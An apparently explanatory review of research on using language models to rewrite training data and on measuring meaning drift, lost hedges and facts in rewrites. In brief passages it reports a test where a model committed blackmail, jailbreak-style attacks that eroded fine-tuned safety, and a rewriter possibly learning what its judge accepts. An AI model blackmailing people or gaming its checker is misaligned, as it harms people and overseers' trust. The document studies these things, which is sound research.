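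Clauday's summary of that work, *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, reports that in a test where a model had an opportunity to commit blackmail, training on good responses reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses reduced it to 3%. Another website, CalcSnippets, says Anthropic added the deliberation by rewriting the responses. If so, the added moral reasoning counts as a repair, not meaning drift.

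### Improving ordinary instruction data

Developers also revise harmless sample answers to try to make them more useful. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Reflection-Tuning* with Alpaca, a public set of 52,002 instructions and answers that an older OpenAI model had generated. ChatGPT criticised each instruction on criteria such as ambiguity and complexity, then wrote a new instruction with an answer. In a second pass, it criticised the new answer's helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and detail, and wrote a better one. The team always kept the new version.

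The average answer grew from 65.5 tokens to 377.2. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with a reference model's, the model trained on the new data had a win rate of 77%, compared with 26% for the original Alpaca model. Some of this gain may come from a judge's preference for longer answers. The original Alpaca model was also built on an earlier version of Llama, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

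The wording of the prompts encourages models to lengthen answers. *Selective Reflection-Tuning* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) includes one version that opens with the question "Why this answer is not good for the given instruction?" and then asks for a better answer, "as detailed as possible". The critic therefore has to find a fault, even in a short answer that is already correct and complete.

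*Selective Reflection-Tuning* adds a choice between old and new. The model that will learn from the data, called the student, makes the choice with two scores based on perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. For an instruction x and an answer y, the first score is:

difficulty = perplexity(y given x) / perplexity(y)

A high value means that seeing the instruction does little to help the student predict the answer. The method keeps whichever instruction and answer have the higher value, on the view that harder examples teach more. The second score reverses the roles:

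feasibility = perplexity(x given y) / perplexity(x)

A low value means that the student model can easily predict the instruction from the answer. The team compare the old and new answers and prefer the one with the lower value. If that is the old answer, they discard the whole example so that the remaining answers have a similar style. The final set had 37,114 of Alpaca's 52,002 examples.

Neither score measures accuracy. An answer that restates the question and then gets it wrong could score well on feasibility. The paper's example of a low-scoring answer is "Declarative sentence", given in response to a request to identify the type of the sentence "I drove to the store yesterday". The answer is correct and complete, but the question is hard to work out from it. Li and colleagues call it vague and in need of improvement.

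Choosing between versions helped less than rewriting did. The team also applied the method to WizardLM, another instruction dataset, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting models on 218 test instructions. The model trained with selection beat one trained on the original data by 150 wins to 28, with 40 ties. It beat a model trained on all the rewrites by only 68 to 53, though it used about a third less data. Three human judges also preferred the model trained with selection to the original WizardLM model, by 57 to 28 with 23 ties.

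### When the student rewrites the reference answers

ChatGPT's rewrites may be better than the originals but still sound unlike the model learning from them. Training a model on answers it would be unlikely to write can damage abilities it already has, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Yang, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Distillation Bridges Distribution Gap in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to reduce the damage by having the model being trained rewrite the reference answers in its own words.

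The student receives an instruction, the reference answer and the request "Using the reference answer as a guide, write your own response." For maths problems, a program extracts the final answer from the rewrite. If it matches the reference, the rewrite goes into the training data; otherwise, the original answer does. This method therefore loses no examples, unlike the selective method of Li and colleagues.

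Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat on several datasets, with and without rewriting. They measured how often it responded safely to harmful requests that contained text added to defeat its safeguards, and how often GPT-4 preferred its answers to those of a reference model.

| Further training | Safe responses under attack | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 66.0% |
| Maths, original answers | 54.8% | 23.4% |
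| Maths, rewritten answers | 65.6% | 66.7% |
| Alpaca, original answers | 52.7% | 27.6% |
| Alpaca, rewritten answers | 86.2% | 65.1% |
| Programming, original answers | 83.7% | 76.5% |
| Programming, rewritten answers | 88.7% | 76.1% |

Rewriting prevented much of the loss in safety in all three cases and also raised the maths score from 31.9% to 34.4%. The student had already learned to behave as a cautious assistant, and training on answers in its own words changes that behaviour less. But a student that rewrites answers in its own words could also replace an opinion in the reference with its own. Checking that the final answer to a maths problem matches the reference would not detect this, and the check can't be applied to an essay, which has no final answer.

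Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, let the student model try each maths problem before it sees a solution. Correct attempts go straight into the training data. If an attempt is wrong, the student tries again with guidance, and the method uses the expert's solution only when needed.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, give the student model a small add-on trained to rewrite answers. A program checks the final answer in each rewrite, and if it is right, the model DeepSeek-V3.2 judges whether the reasoning is consistent and sound. If a rewrite fails either check, they use the original answer instead.

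The gate rejects many rewrites. With a three-billion-parameter Llama model, 66% of rewrites made with Yang and colleagues' prompt passed, as did 67% of those made with Zhao and colleagues' method and 75% of those from the trained rewriter. With a one-billion-parameter model, the figures were 53%, 53% and 60%. The trained rewriter was trained using the same check that was later used to measure its pass rate, so part of its lead may come from learning what the judge accepts. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has independently compared the judge's verdicts on reasoning with human judgements.

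The rewrites still seem to have been useful. When Wang and colleagues trained the three-billion-parameter model on the original maths solutions, its average score on general tests fell from 45.2 to 37.3. When they used the trained rewriter's versions, it fell only to 43.2, and the model's maths improved nearly as much.

### Does a revision fix only the named fault?

The evaluations of constitutional revision could produce good results even if revisions routinely removed harmless material along with the harmful. Bai and colleagues scored revisions for harmlessness and helpfulness, Zhang tested the finished model, and Bell and colleagues evaluated the constitutions and the models trained with them.

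An example from Zhang suggests that this can happen. A user asks which bank robbers in history were most effective at getting away with it, and the model begins a list with John Dillinger. The critique finds no offensive content in the answer and objects only that the question hints at admiration for criminals. Adding a sentence about the victims would have addressed that objection. Instead, the revision opens with the severity of crime and its effect on society, and the part that Zhang prints is a moral lesson that names no robbers.

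The problem may not show up in these studies because researchers choose requests that are likely to produce harmful answers, and an answer like the one about grocery theft contains almost nothing worth keeping. A better test would use answers that are only partly harmful, such as the one about the blocked drain, where only the mixture of cleaning products was dangerous. People could mark the harmless parts before revision and count how many remain afterwards.

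In Bell and colleagues' method, the critic lists the changes an answer requires. That list could be a starting point for checking revisions of answers already in a dataset. A checker could compare the old and new answers and check whether each difference matches an item on the list. If a revision dropped the advice to use a plunger and no item mentioned that advice, the checker would reject the revision. It is unclear how often a model judge would make this comparison correctly.

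But this check works only if the critique is sound, and Bai and colleagues found that critiques often are not. In the fourth round of the grocery example, the critique included an instruction to stop discussing the legal consequences of theft. The revision left that discussion out, so a checker that compared it with the critique would have accepted the loss. A developer would also need to check the critique against the answer before the model revises the answer.

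## How is a change of meaning measured, and what does each measure miss?

A developer checking a revision against a list of requested changes needs a way to tell whether two texts differ in meaning. The available measures range from counting words to asking a large model, and the ones that take less compute mostly detect changes in wording.

### Counting numbers, names and words

The measures that take the least computation don't use a model. A short program can calculate what share of the numerals in the source reappear in the rewrite. It can do the same for capitalised words, as a rough stand-in for names, and divide the rewrite's word count by the source's to get a length ratio.

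These counts catch one simple kind of loss. *Secret Keepers* (Sourati, Ozcan and colleagues, 2024) quotes part of a student's essay that begins by saying it has been raining "for the past 10 days". A model asked to rephrase the essay wrote that it had been raining "continuously". A count of numerals would show that the 10 is missing.

The counts of numerals and names can't detect a change of meaning in the sentence "The policy may reduce theft in some towns, but critics say it treats the poor unfairly." It contains neither, so every rewrite gets full marks. The table also shows word overlap, which is the number of distinct words the two versions share divided by the number of distinct words that appear in either.

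| Rewrite | Numbers and names kept | Length ratio | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful paraphrase | all | 1.00 | 0.43 |
| "May" made certain | all | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Charge softened | all | 1.13 | 0.60 |

Word overlap ranks the three rewrites backwards. The faithful paraphrase scores lowest, and the version that turns a possibility into a promise scores highest.

*Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) compared short instructions with versions that reversed them and versions that restated them faithfully. Word overlap with the original was about 0.72 for a typical reversal and 0.06 for a full restatement, because reversing an instruction changes only a word or two, while fully restating it replaces nearly all of them.

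### Cosine similarity

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u is the source's vector and v is the rewrite's. The product u · v multiplies each number in u by the number in the same position in v and adds up the results. ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine similarity, u · v divided by ‖u‖‖v‖, is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

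Cosine similarity treats paraphrases somewhat more fairly than word overlap does, because words like "cut" and "reduce" have similar vectors, but it can still score a contradiction above a paraphrase. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025) compares several sentences with "Global warming is real" using MPNet, a widely used embedding model. "Global warming is a hoax" scored 0.81, and "There is no doubt that global warming is real" scored 0.78.

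One cause is that these models learn a word's meaning from the words around it, as Truong and colleagues explain, and "may" and "will" appear in much the same contexts. Another is that many models average the vectors of a sentence's words to get one vector for the whole sentence. Changing "may" to "will" replaces one word in 16 with a word that has a similar vector, so the average barely moves. The faithful paraphrase replaces six of the source's words and reorders the rest. Each synonym shifts the average slightly, and together they may shift it more than the change of certainty does.

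The problem gets worse as texts get longer, because each word is a smaller part of the whole. *Finding Meaning in Embeddings* (2026) identifies sentence length as the strongest limit on how well embeddings register inserted words. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants gave a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

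Frias tested nine embedding set-ups on 20 instructions each. In all 180 comparisons, reversing an instruction's meaning changed the embedding less than restating it faithfully. But when Frias matched the reversals and restatements for word overlap, the reversals changed the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. Embeddings therefore carry some information about meaning, but differences in wording usually affect them more.

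Frias also examined a check already used in a working system. Altered instructions scored between 0.832 and 0.9997 for similarity to the original, and faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, so no cut-off could separate them. Weakening "must" to "should" was among the hardest changes to detect. In one set of tests, every instruction weakened this way scored higher than every faithful rewrite. The sets were small, with 56 altered instructions and 15 faithful rewrites in total, and one person labelled them.

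Training an embedding model on better examples helps with some of this. After Truong and colleagues trained MPNet on negated and hedged sentences, the "hoax" sentence's score fell to 0.39 and the "no doubt" sentence's score rose to 0.85. But they taught the model that "I will probably go to school" is a good match for "I will go to school". That makes sense for separating hedges from denials, but a developer checking rewrites for lost hedges would want the model to treat those two sentences as a poor match.

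The softened accusation changes more words than "will" does, so it may move the embedding further. But a developer still could not tell from the score whether the rewrite had removed the critics' charge or only reworded it.

### Matching words one at a time

BERTScore avoids squeezing a whole sentence into one vector. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, designed it to compare machine translations and image captions with versions written by people. It gives each token its own vector, which depends on the surrounding words, and matches each token to the most similar one in the other text:

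R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ (xᵢ · x′ⱼ)

P = (1/|x′|) Σⱼ maxᵢ (xᵢ · x′ⱼ)

F = 2PR / (P + R)

In these formulas, x is the source, x′ is the rewrite, and |x| and |x′| are their lengths in tokens. xᵢ and x′ⱼ are the vectors for the source's i-th token and the rewrite's j-th token. All the vectors have length 1, so xᵢ · x′ⱼ is the cosine similarity of the two tokens' vectors. Recall, R, is the average similarity between each source token and its best match in the rewrite. Precision, P, is the same average taken over the rewrite's tokens, each matched to the source. F combines R and P into one score.

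BERTScore penalizes synonyms less than exact-match measures do. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the reference sentence is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU, an older exact-match measure, scores "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars".

Changing a claim's certainty from "may" to "will" still has little effect on the score. Of the source's 16 words, 15 also appear in the "will" version. If each word counts as one token, recall would be about 15/16, or 0.94, even if "may" matched nothing. In practice "may" would match "will" fairly well, so recall would be higher. An optional setting that gives rare words more weight would probably shrink the effect further, because "may" and "will" are common.

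BERTScore should respond more to the softened charge, since "unfairly" has no close counterpart in that rewrite and "questions" has none in the source. But it would also lower the faithful paraphrase's score for every synonym, so a developer who saw only the final scores could not tell which deductions reflected a change in meaning.

BERTScores tend to fall in a narrow range, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score for random pairs of sentences. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but leaves their order unchanged, so a rewrite that scored too high before still scores too high.

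### Four measures on 91,953 abstracts

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, applied four of the low-compute measures to rewrites of 4,000 abstracts published in a scientific journal between 2009 and 2018. Each of 23 model versions from three companies reduced every abstract to bullet points, then expanded these into a new abstract. This produced 91,953 usable rewrites.

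| Measure | Lowest average for any version | Highest average for any version |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.899 | 0.946 |
| Share of numerals kept | 0.748 | 0.904 |
| Share of capitalised terms kept | 0.704 | 0.870 |
| Length ratio | 0.901 | 1.361 |

Pairs of unrelated abstracts had an average cosine similarity of only 0.109, so the rewrites' higher scores are good evidence that they still described the same studies. The scores are much weaker evidence that the rewrites reported the findings accurately, because an abstract that overstates a result is still about the same experiment.

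The scores for numerals are also inflated, because about a third of the original abstracts contained no numerals and the method gives these a perfect score. Without them, the average share kept would be about 63% for the lowest-scoring version and 86% for the highest. Some of the missing numerals may survive in another form, since the program would count 0.37 as lost if the rewrite used 37%.

Two people also compared 80 of the rewrites, 40 by GPT-5 and 40 by Llama 4 Maverick, with the originals. Both noted missing details, such as the name of a method. Between them, they also found lost hedges and added claims. One rewrite dropped the word "weakly" from a reported increase, another described a laboratory procedure that was not in the original, and a third narrowed a finding about Eurasians to "Europeans and East Asians".

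Nakajima and Mizuno were mainly studying software that detects AI-written text, and they used these checks to look for serious damage to the content. The readers recorded the kinds of change but not how often they occurred, so the study can't give a rate of meaning drift. It shows that drift occurs in collections with average cosine similarities of around 0.9.

### Does each text follow from the other?

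An entailment model reads two texts and predicts whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. Running it in both directions comes close to Kaliutau's test of whether two texts permit the same situations. A perfect entailment model would give these answers for the policy sentence:

| Rewrite | Does it follow from the source? | Does the source follow from it? |
|---|---|---|
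| Faithful paraphrase | yes | yes |
| "May" made certain | no | yes |
| Charge softened | arguably | no |

Meaning has to be checked in both directions. Checking only whether the source supports the rewrite would catch the change to "will" but could miss the softened charge, since the critics arguably do have questions. Checking only whether the rewrite supports the source would catch the softened charge but miss "will". Using both checks would still miss a change of emphasis, such as moving the critics to the front of the sentence.

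In Frias, a real entailment model ranked a faithful rewrite above an altered one 83% of the time on the first set of instructions but only 53% of the time on a separately written set. Guessing would give 50%. The 53% comes from so few examples that the model's true accuracy on that set could be anywhere from below chance to moderately good.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) tests six automatic measures of whether a source supports a summary. Some use entailment models, while others estimate how likely the summary is given the source or pose the check as a question. The paper scores each summary sentence against the most similar passages in the source, keeps the best score, and averages these scores across sentences.

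They then had GPT-4o edit the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their accuracy, including paraphrasing, simplifying and swapping in synonyms. A good measure should give nearly the same score before and after. These are the average scores for summaries of European human rights judgments:

| Measure | Original | Paraphrased | Made more concise | Unrelated source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
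| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.58 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.42 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 |
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |

MiniCheck and UniEval scores were fairly steady, but AlignScore, SummaC-Conv and BARTScore all fell sharply after a paraphrase and rose when GPT-4o inserted a sentence from the source that was unrelated to the summary. The inserted sentence is accurate, so a higher score is defensible, but it means that copying from the source can raise the score. A developer who used these three measures to select rewrites would tend to keep the ones that changed least, which defeats the purpose of paraphrase augmentation.

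The scores also varied greatly between kinds of text. AlignScore gave human-written summaries of science fiction stories an average of 0.18, compared with 0.52 for the legal summaries, so a cut-off that suits one collection could reject nearly everything in another.

The results for negation, one of the seven edits, are hard to interpret. Mujahid and colleagues asked for negations that left the meaning unchanged, and on the legal summaries these cut MiniCheck's score from 0.84 to 0.40 and UniEval's from 0.82 to 0.39. At least some of the drop may be correct, although the researchers treat it as a weakness in the measures. In an example they print from the computer science summaries, the edit changed a statement that certain neural networks learn from observations of fluids into a statement that they do not. Nobody checked the edits by hand, though an automatic check found few contradictions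 in the other six kinds.

### Key points and model judges

In Yu and Xiong's method of sorting key points, a language model lists the separate claims in the source, then marks each one as supported, omitted or contradicted by the rewrite. A developer can then see which claim went missing, which isn't possible with a single similarity score.

The result depends on how the model words the list. If it records that "the policy reduces theft in some towns", the source's "may" is lost and the "will" version passes. Even a list that keeps "may" could let "will" through, because "will reduce theft" implies "may reduce theft". The faithful paraphrase should pass, and the softened rewrite should fail if the list includes the critics' charge of unfairness.

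Checking a rewrite against a list of the source's key points also misses anything the rewriter added. For example, the dialogue about the Duluth postcard could include every key point of the web page, and the check would still miss the invented trees. Listing the rewrite's key points as well and checking them against the source would reveal additions and should catch "will" too, but it would roughly double the work.

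A model judge can check for any difference that a developer can describe, including a change of emphasis or blame. In principle, it could pass the faithful paraphrase and reject both altered versions. But if a developer asks whether two texts say "the same thing", the judge has to decide whether a lost hedge counts as a difference. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *From 'May' to 'Is'* by asking only which of two texts expresses greater certainty.

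### Do people agree about what changed?

Researchers usually test automatic measures against human judgement, but people often disagree about whether a rewrite has changed the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?*, Wu, Ho and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite claims from scientific papers. In some prompts they told it to impress reviewers or sound more cautious, and in others to insert a single cautious or decorative word. Four of the researchers then judged whether 282 of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

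The annotators made 391 judgements and found that the meaning was preserved in 81.8% of them. But one annotator saw a change in 4.7% of the rewrites they judged, while another saw one in 32.7%. The annotators worked on different claims, so some of this gap may be due to chance.

Two people judged 109 of the claims and agreed on 78.9% of them. Much of that agreement could be chance, because they answered "same meaning" so often. Two people who each gave that answer at random 83% of the time would agree on about 72% of claims. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.25, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

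Wu and colleagues point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when one answer dominates. AC1, an alternative statistic that is less sensitive to this, was 0.71. Both results are compatible with people mostly agreeing that changes are uncommon but disagreeing about where they are. The published figures imply that at least one of the two people saw a change in 30 of the 109 claims, and that both did in only seven.

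The instructions may explain some of the disagreement. Annotators had to imagine checking both claims and report a change if any possible evidence would support one but not the other. By that rule, "approximately 20% better" differs from "20% better". But the instructions also treated "arguably outperforms" and "consistently outperforms" as having the same meaning, on the grounds that only the tone had changed. A method that won three tests out of four might arguably outperform its rival without consistently outperforming it, so the rule should count this as a change too.

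The sample of cautious rewrites also excluded those in which the model had put a hedge just before a number or comparison. Wu and colleagues removed these because they wanted to study style separately from meaning, but the 81.8% figure therefore leaves out some of the clearest changes in how firmly the text commits to a claim.

Before testing a measure against human labels, a developer needs to decide whether removing a hedge or softening an accusation counts as a change of meaning. It would also help to have several people judge each rewrite and to keep the cases they disagree on, since a measure that performs well only on the obvious cases may miss the changes that matter most.

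### Measuring quality regression

Even a faithful rewrite can lower a text's quality, so developers need to measure quality separately. The measure that takes the least compute is a quality classifier, a model that scores a text for its likely value in training. To detect a drop in quality, the developer has to compare the scores of the original and the rewrite. RePro's gate scores only the rewrite, so a rewrite that made an excellent page worse could still pass.

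Classifiers that score one text at a time can't detect uniformity across a collection. A developer can look for it by counting how many rewrites begin with the same words, as Niklaus and colleagues did, or by calculating the share of three- or four-word sequences in a collection that are distinct. Larger collections naturally repeat more phrases, so a comparison of source and rewritten text should use equal amounts of each. Rewrites can be longer than their originals, as 63.7% were in Nakajima and Mizuno's study.

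Their study also shows how recognisable a rewriter's style can be. They trained small classifiers to distinguish one model version's rewrites from human-written abstracts. When set to wrongly flag about 1% of human abstracts, the typical classifier caught 99.9% of new rewrites from the same version. One of the two readers also noticed stock phrases, such as calling cancer "a complex and multifaceted disease". A shared style isn't necessarily harmful, and these tests don't measure its effect on a model trained on the rewrites.

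The most direct test is to train some small models on the sources and others on the rewrites, then compare their performance. This is also the most expensive test, and small differences may be noise, since results varied between Niklaus and colleagues' repeated runs. Both training sets should contain the same amount of distinct text, or a benefit from variety could hide a loss of quality.

Training a model on the rewritten data and benchmarking it evaluates the collection as a whole. This doesn't show which rewrites are bad, and it covers only what the benchmarks test. But it can expose problems that comparing the rewrites with the originals would miss, such as the unexpected function names that Fujii and colleagues' model used after training on tidied code.

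## Which facts and qualifications are lost in rewriting?

Words such as "may" and "suggests" take up little room in a sentence, so a rewriter can drop them and still produce fluent text on the same topic. Belem and colleagues measured how often models make claims sound more or less certain. They suppose that a function c gives the certainty a text expresses, from 0 to 1. For a source x and a rewrite x′, the change is

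δ = c(x′) − c(x)

Certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. It counts both slight and large changes, whether they weaken or strengthen a claim.

In practice, the team never computes c. They tried existing classifiers that score one text at a time, but these gave nearly the top score to any fairly confident sentence. One gave 0.997 to a sentence saying findings "suggested" the liver's importance in a disease, and 0.999 to a version saying they "strongly support" it.

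The team therefore had a model, GPT-5.4-mini, compare each source with its rewrite, without telling it which was which. The model rated which text was more confident on a five-point scale, with "no clear difference" in the middle. It judged every pair twice, in opposite orders. If it picked different texts the two times, the team counted the pair as unchanged.

### How reliable is the judge?

Belem and colleagues tested the judge against 129 people, who each compared 20 pairs of texts. The people agreed only weakly with each other, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a chance-corrected measure like kappa) of about 0.25. The judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.47 with the average human verdict, compared with 0.34 between a typical person's verdicts and the average of everyone else's. The judge therefore did at least as well as a typical person, though neither matched the average closely.

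The team also tested an earlier version of the judge on sentences whose certainty they had deliberately changed. It detected 99 of 100 weakened claims and 91 of 100 strengthened ones. But it also flagged a change in 13 of 100 pairs meant to be equally certain, and rated the new version more certain in nine of those. Some of the distortion the team found is therefore probably false alarms, although human checkers often disagreed about the "equal" pairs too.

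### How often does certainty change?

The study used 397 sentences stating scientific findings and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences came from a group that a classifier had marked as uncertain, so they contain more hedges than ordinary reports do. Five models paraphrased every sentence. They also rewrote the findings in the style of The New York Times and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. These are the percentages of rewrites whose certainty changed:

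| Rewriter | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | X-rays, paraphrased | X-rays, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

Most of the changes were slight. When the team counted only pairs in which the judge found one text clearly more confident, the rate for news rewrites fell to between 4.3% and 15.6%. A classifier from earlier research, used in place of the judge, found changes in 25% to 36% of the paraphrased findings. The rate therefore depends heavily on the measure and on how large a change must be to count.

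For a training corpus, the direction of changes in certainty matters more than their size. On the scientific findings, three of the five models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while GPT-5.4-nano and Llama did both about equally often. On the X-ray sentences, four models raised certainty more often than they lowered it, and Llama did the opposite.

Tentative sentences have more room to become confident, so mostly tentative sources could produce a lean toward confidence. To rule this out, Belem and colleagues compared the least certain quarter of the findings with the most certain quarter. Every model except GPT-5.4-nano strengthened 50% to 75% of the tentative findings but weakened only 20% to 50% of the firm ones. Carefully hedged sentences are therefore the most at risk in rewriting.

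In pretraining, rewriters usually work on whole pages, so the team also tested 500 research abstracts and 800 full sets of X-ray findings. Certainty changed in 15% to 25% of the claims that the judge could match between an abstract and its rewrite, and the models raised it 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. In the X-ray reports, certainty changed in only 2% to 5% of sentences. Nobody has validated the judge against human judgments on whole documents. One of the tasks was also to summarise an abstract in a single sentence, which leaves little room for hedges.

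### What do the changes look like?

Gemini's paraphrase of one source changes a statement that the happiness following a birth "may be" strongest the first time to say that it "is". Another source reports that three in four participants "perceived" alcohol advertisements to breach an advertising code. Claude's version replaces "perceived" with "identified", which turns an impression into a fact. The news rewrites often begin with phrases such as "Scientists have discovered" where the source only offered evidence.

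Shortening the text explains some of this, since shorter rewrites were more likely to sound certain. But even in news rewrites within one word of the source's length, several models strengthened about half of the claims.

Rewriting can remove facts as well as hedges. In one source, bleeding led 242 patients (4.7%) on one drug to stop treatment, compared with 95 (1.7%) on another. The rewrite reports only that "significantly more patients" stopped, which is true, but a reader can no longer tell that stopping was rare in both groups. In an X-ray report, a heart that "appears top normal in size", meaning at the upper limit of normal, becomes "a normal size", which loses both a hedge and a measurement.

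A rewrite can also lose precision while keeping the numbers. In the cautious rewrites that Wu and colleagues collected, hedges before numbers, such as "roughly 30%" for "30%", made claims harder to refute. Nnamdi and colleagues (2026), whom Kaliutau cites, distinguish a class of error they call "epistemic erosion" from hallucination, the invention of facts.

Belem and colleagues could not establish why models tend to make claims sound more certain. They tested whether a model strengthens the claims it already treats as true, and found almost no relationship. They suggest that models may learn the confident tone of science journalism from their training text, or learn to sound decisive because people rating answers prefer it. The second idea has some support from research on question answering, but nobody has tested it on rewriting.

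### Do journalists do the same?

People also exaggerate findings. Belem and colleagues cite earlier studies showing that around 30% of scientific findings are stated more strongly in the media. The findings used in their own study were paired with sentences from real news stories, so they could run the same judge on the journalists' and the models' versions. It detected a change in certainty, in either direction, in 23.9% of the journalists' sentences and 44.3% to 75.3% of the models' news rewrites.

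The comparison may favor the journalists. Belem and colleagues kept only findings whose news version people rated as a close match in content, which could have removed the least faithful reporting. A journalist also has a whole article to mention doubts, while the models had one sentence. The team treats the result as a rough check on scale, and it makes it less likely that the models are simply copying the average habits of science news.

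### Do settings and instructions help?

A model normally picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. With greedy decoding, the model always picks the most likely token. Belem and colleagues repeated the scientific tasks with greedy decoding to check whether random sampling was causing the distortion. Distortion rose by 9% to 20%, mostly because the models strengthened more claims, which suggests that the models' most likely wording is more confident than the source's. Earlier studies, though, had found that lower temperatures reduced other kinds of drift.

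Larger models did not reliably do better. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 55.7% of the findings it rewrote as news, compared with 74.8% for Haiku. But the full GPT-5.4 changed 46.1%, slightly more than its smallest version did.

Adding three instructions to the prompts for scientific findings helped more. The instructions were to preserve the meaning, invent nothing, and preserve the degree of certainty, and together they cut average distortion from 50.6% to 40.1% for paraphrases and from 64.3% to 41.9% for news. The instruction about certainty also removed most of the models' bias toward changing certainty in one direction, so they raised and lowered it about equally often.

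For someone building a corpus, removing the bias toward certainty matters more than the modest fall in distortion suggests, because the corpus as a whole should no longer sound much more certain than its sources. But balanced errors can still do damage. If a rewriter strengthens tentative claims as much as it weakens firm ones, average certainty stays the same, but the hedges become a less reliable guide to how strong the evidence is.

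### What happens when a rewrite is rewritten?

Some methods pass a text through a model several times, such as Bai and colleagues' method, which uses four rounds of revision. Belem and colleagues tested whether certainty keeps changing over repeated rewrites by having each model paraphrase its own output up to five times and comparing every version with the original.

Nearly all the change to scientific findings came in the first rewrite, but for X-ray sentences the share of strengthened claims kept growing in later rewrites. It rose from 20% to 40% for Claude Haiku 4.5, while the share of weakened claims stayed roughly flat for every model. In one series of rewrites, "There could be tiny pleural effusions" (fluid around the lungs) became "may be present" and then "are present".

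One possible reason is that the X-ray sentences had more markers of uncertainty to lose, with 4.84 per 100 words compared with 1.54 in the findings. The team point out that the two sets of text also differ in other ways.

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps from 20 human-written texts, using six models. A model had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The team tracked the text's toxicity (rude or abusive language), positivity, reading difficulty and length. For each trait, they fitted a straight line relating the end of a chain to its beginning:

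final = I + s × initial

If every further 50 steps followed the same line, with slope s between −1 and 1 and intercept I, the trait would settle at I/(1 − s). This point is called an attractor, and 1 − s is its strength. Suppose 50 steps took one text from reading level 16 to 13, and another from level 8 to 11. Then s is 0.25 and I is 9, so the attractor is level 12 and its strength is 0.75.

Strength measures how little the final level in a chain depends on its starting point, which is slightly different from how alike the texts become. If the final levels were scattered at random, s would be close to 0 and the strength close to 1, even though the texts had not converged.

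When models transformed texts repeatedly, rephrasing produced the weakest attractors (values toward which a trait drifts) and continuing the text produced the strongest, so an instruction to keep the meaning does restrain drift. Toxicity had the strongest attractors of the four traits and quickly fell to almost nothing. GPT-3.5 made texts shorter, while GPT-4o-mini made them longer. Reading difficulty barely changed after one step but changed a great deal over many, so testing only single rewrites would have missed the drift.

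Repeated rewriting also gradually removes facts. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate English texts into another language and back 100 times. After each round, a model judge split the result into separate claims and checked them against the original.

One chain of repeated translation through Thai began with a news story about a lorry driver who was fined after his load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. After two rounds, only one slab fell and the car was only damaged. By the tenth, the car's value had become the penalty, and a bus was fined $50,000. By the hundredth, a small car was receiving $50,000 in compensation.

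News stories lost accuracy roughly five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. When a chain used two models and both languages, the judge found support for only about 6% of claims after ten rounds. The share then fell more slowly, to about 4% after 100 rounds, because few supported claims were left.

A smaller test by Mohamed and colleagues is more relevant, since few developers would translate a page 100 times. They asked models to rephrase 30 news articles repeatedly while preserving their full meaning. Accuracy fell more steadily than in the translation chains and had not clearly levelled off after 100 rounds. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, and stronger ones might lose less accuracy.

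Temperature had a different effect here than in Belem and colleagues' study. With the temperature close to zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and almost none after that, while higher temperatures led to continued losses. The two results are compatible. A model that always picks its most likely wording soon reaches a version that it reproduces with little change, but the first rewrite may already have made the text more confident than the source.

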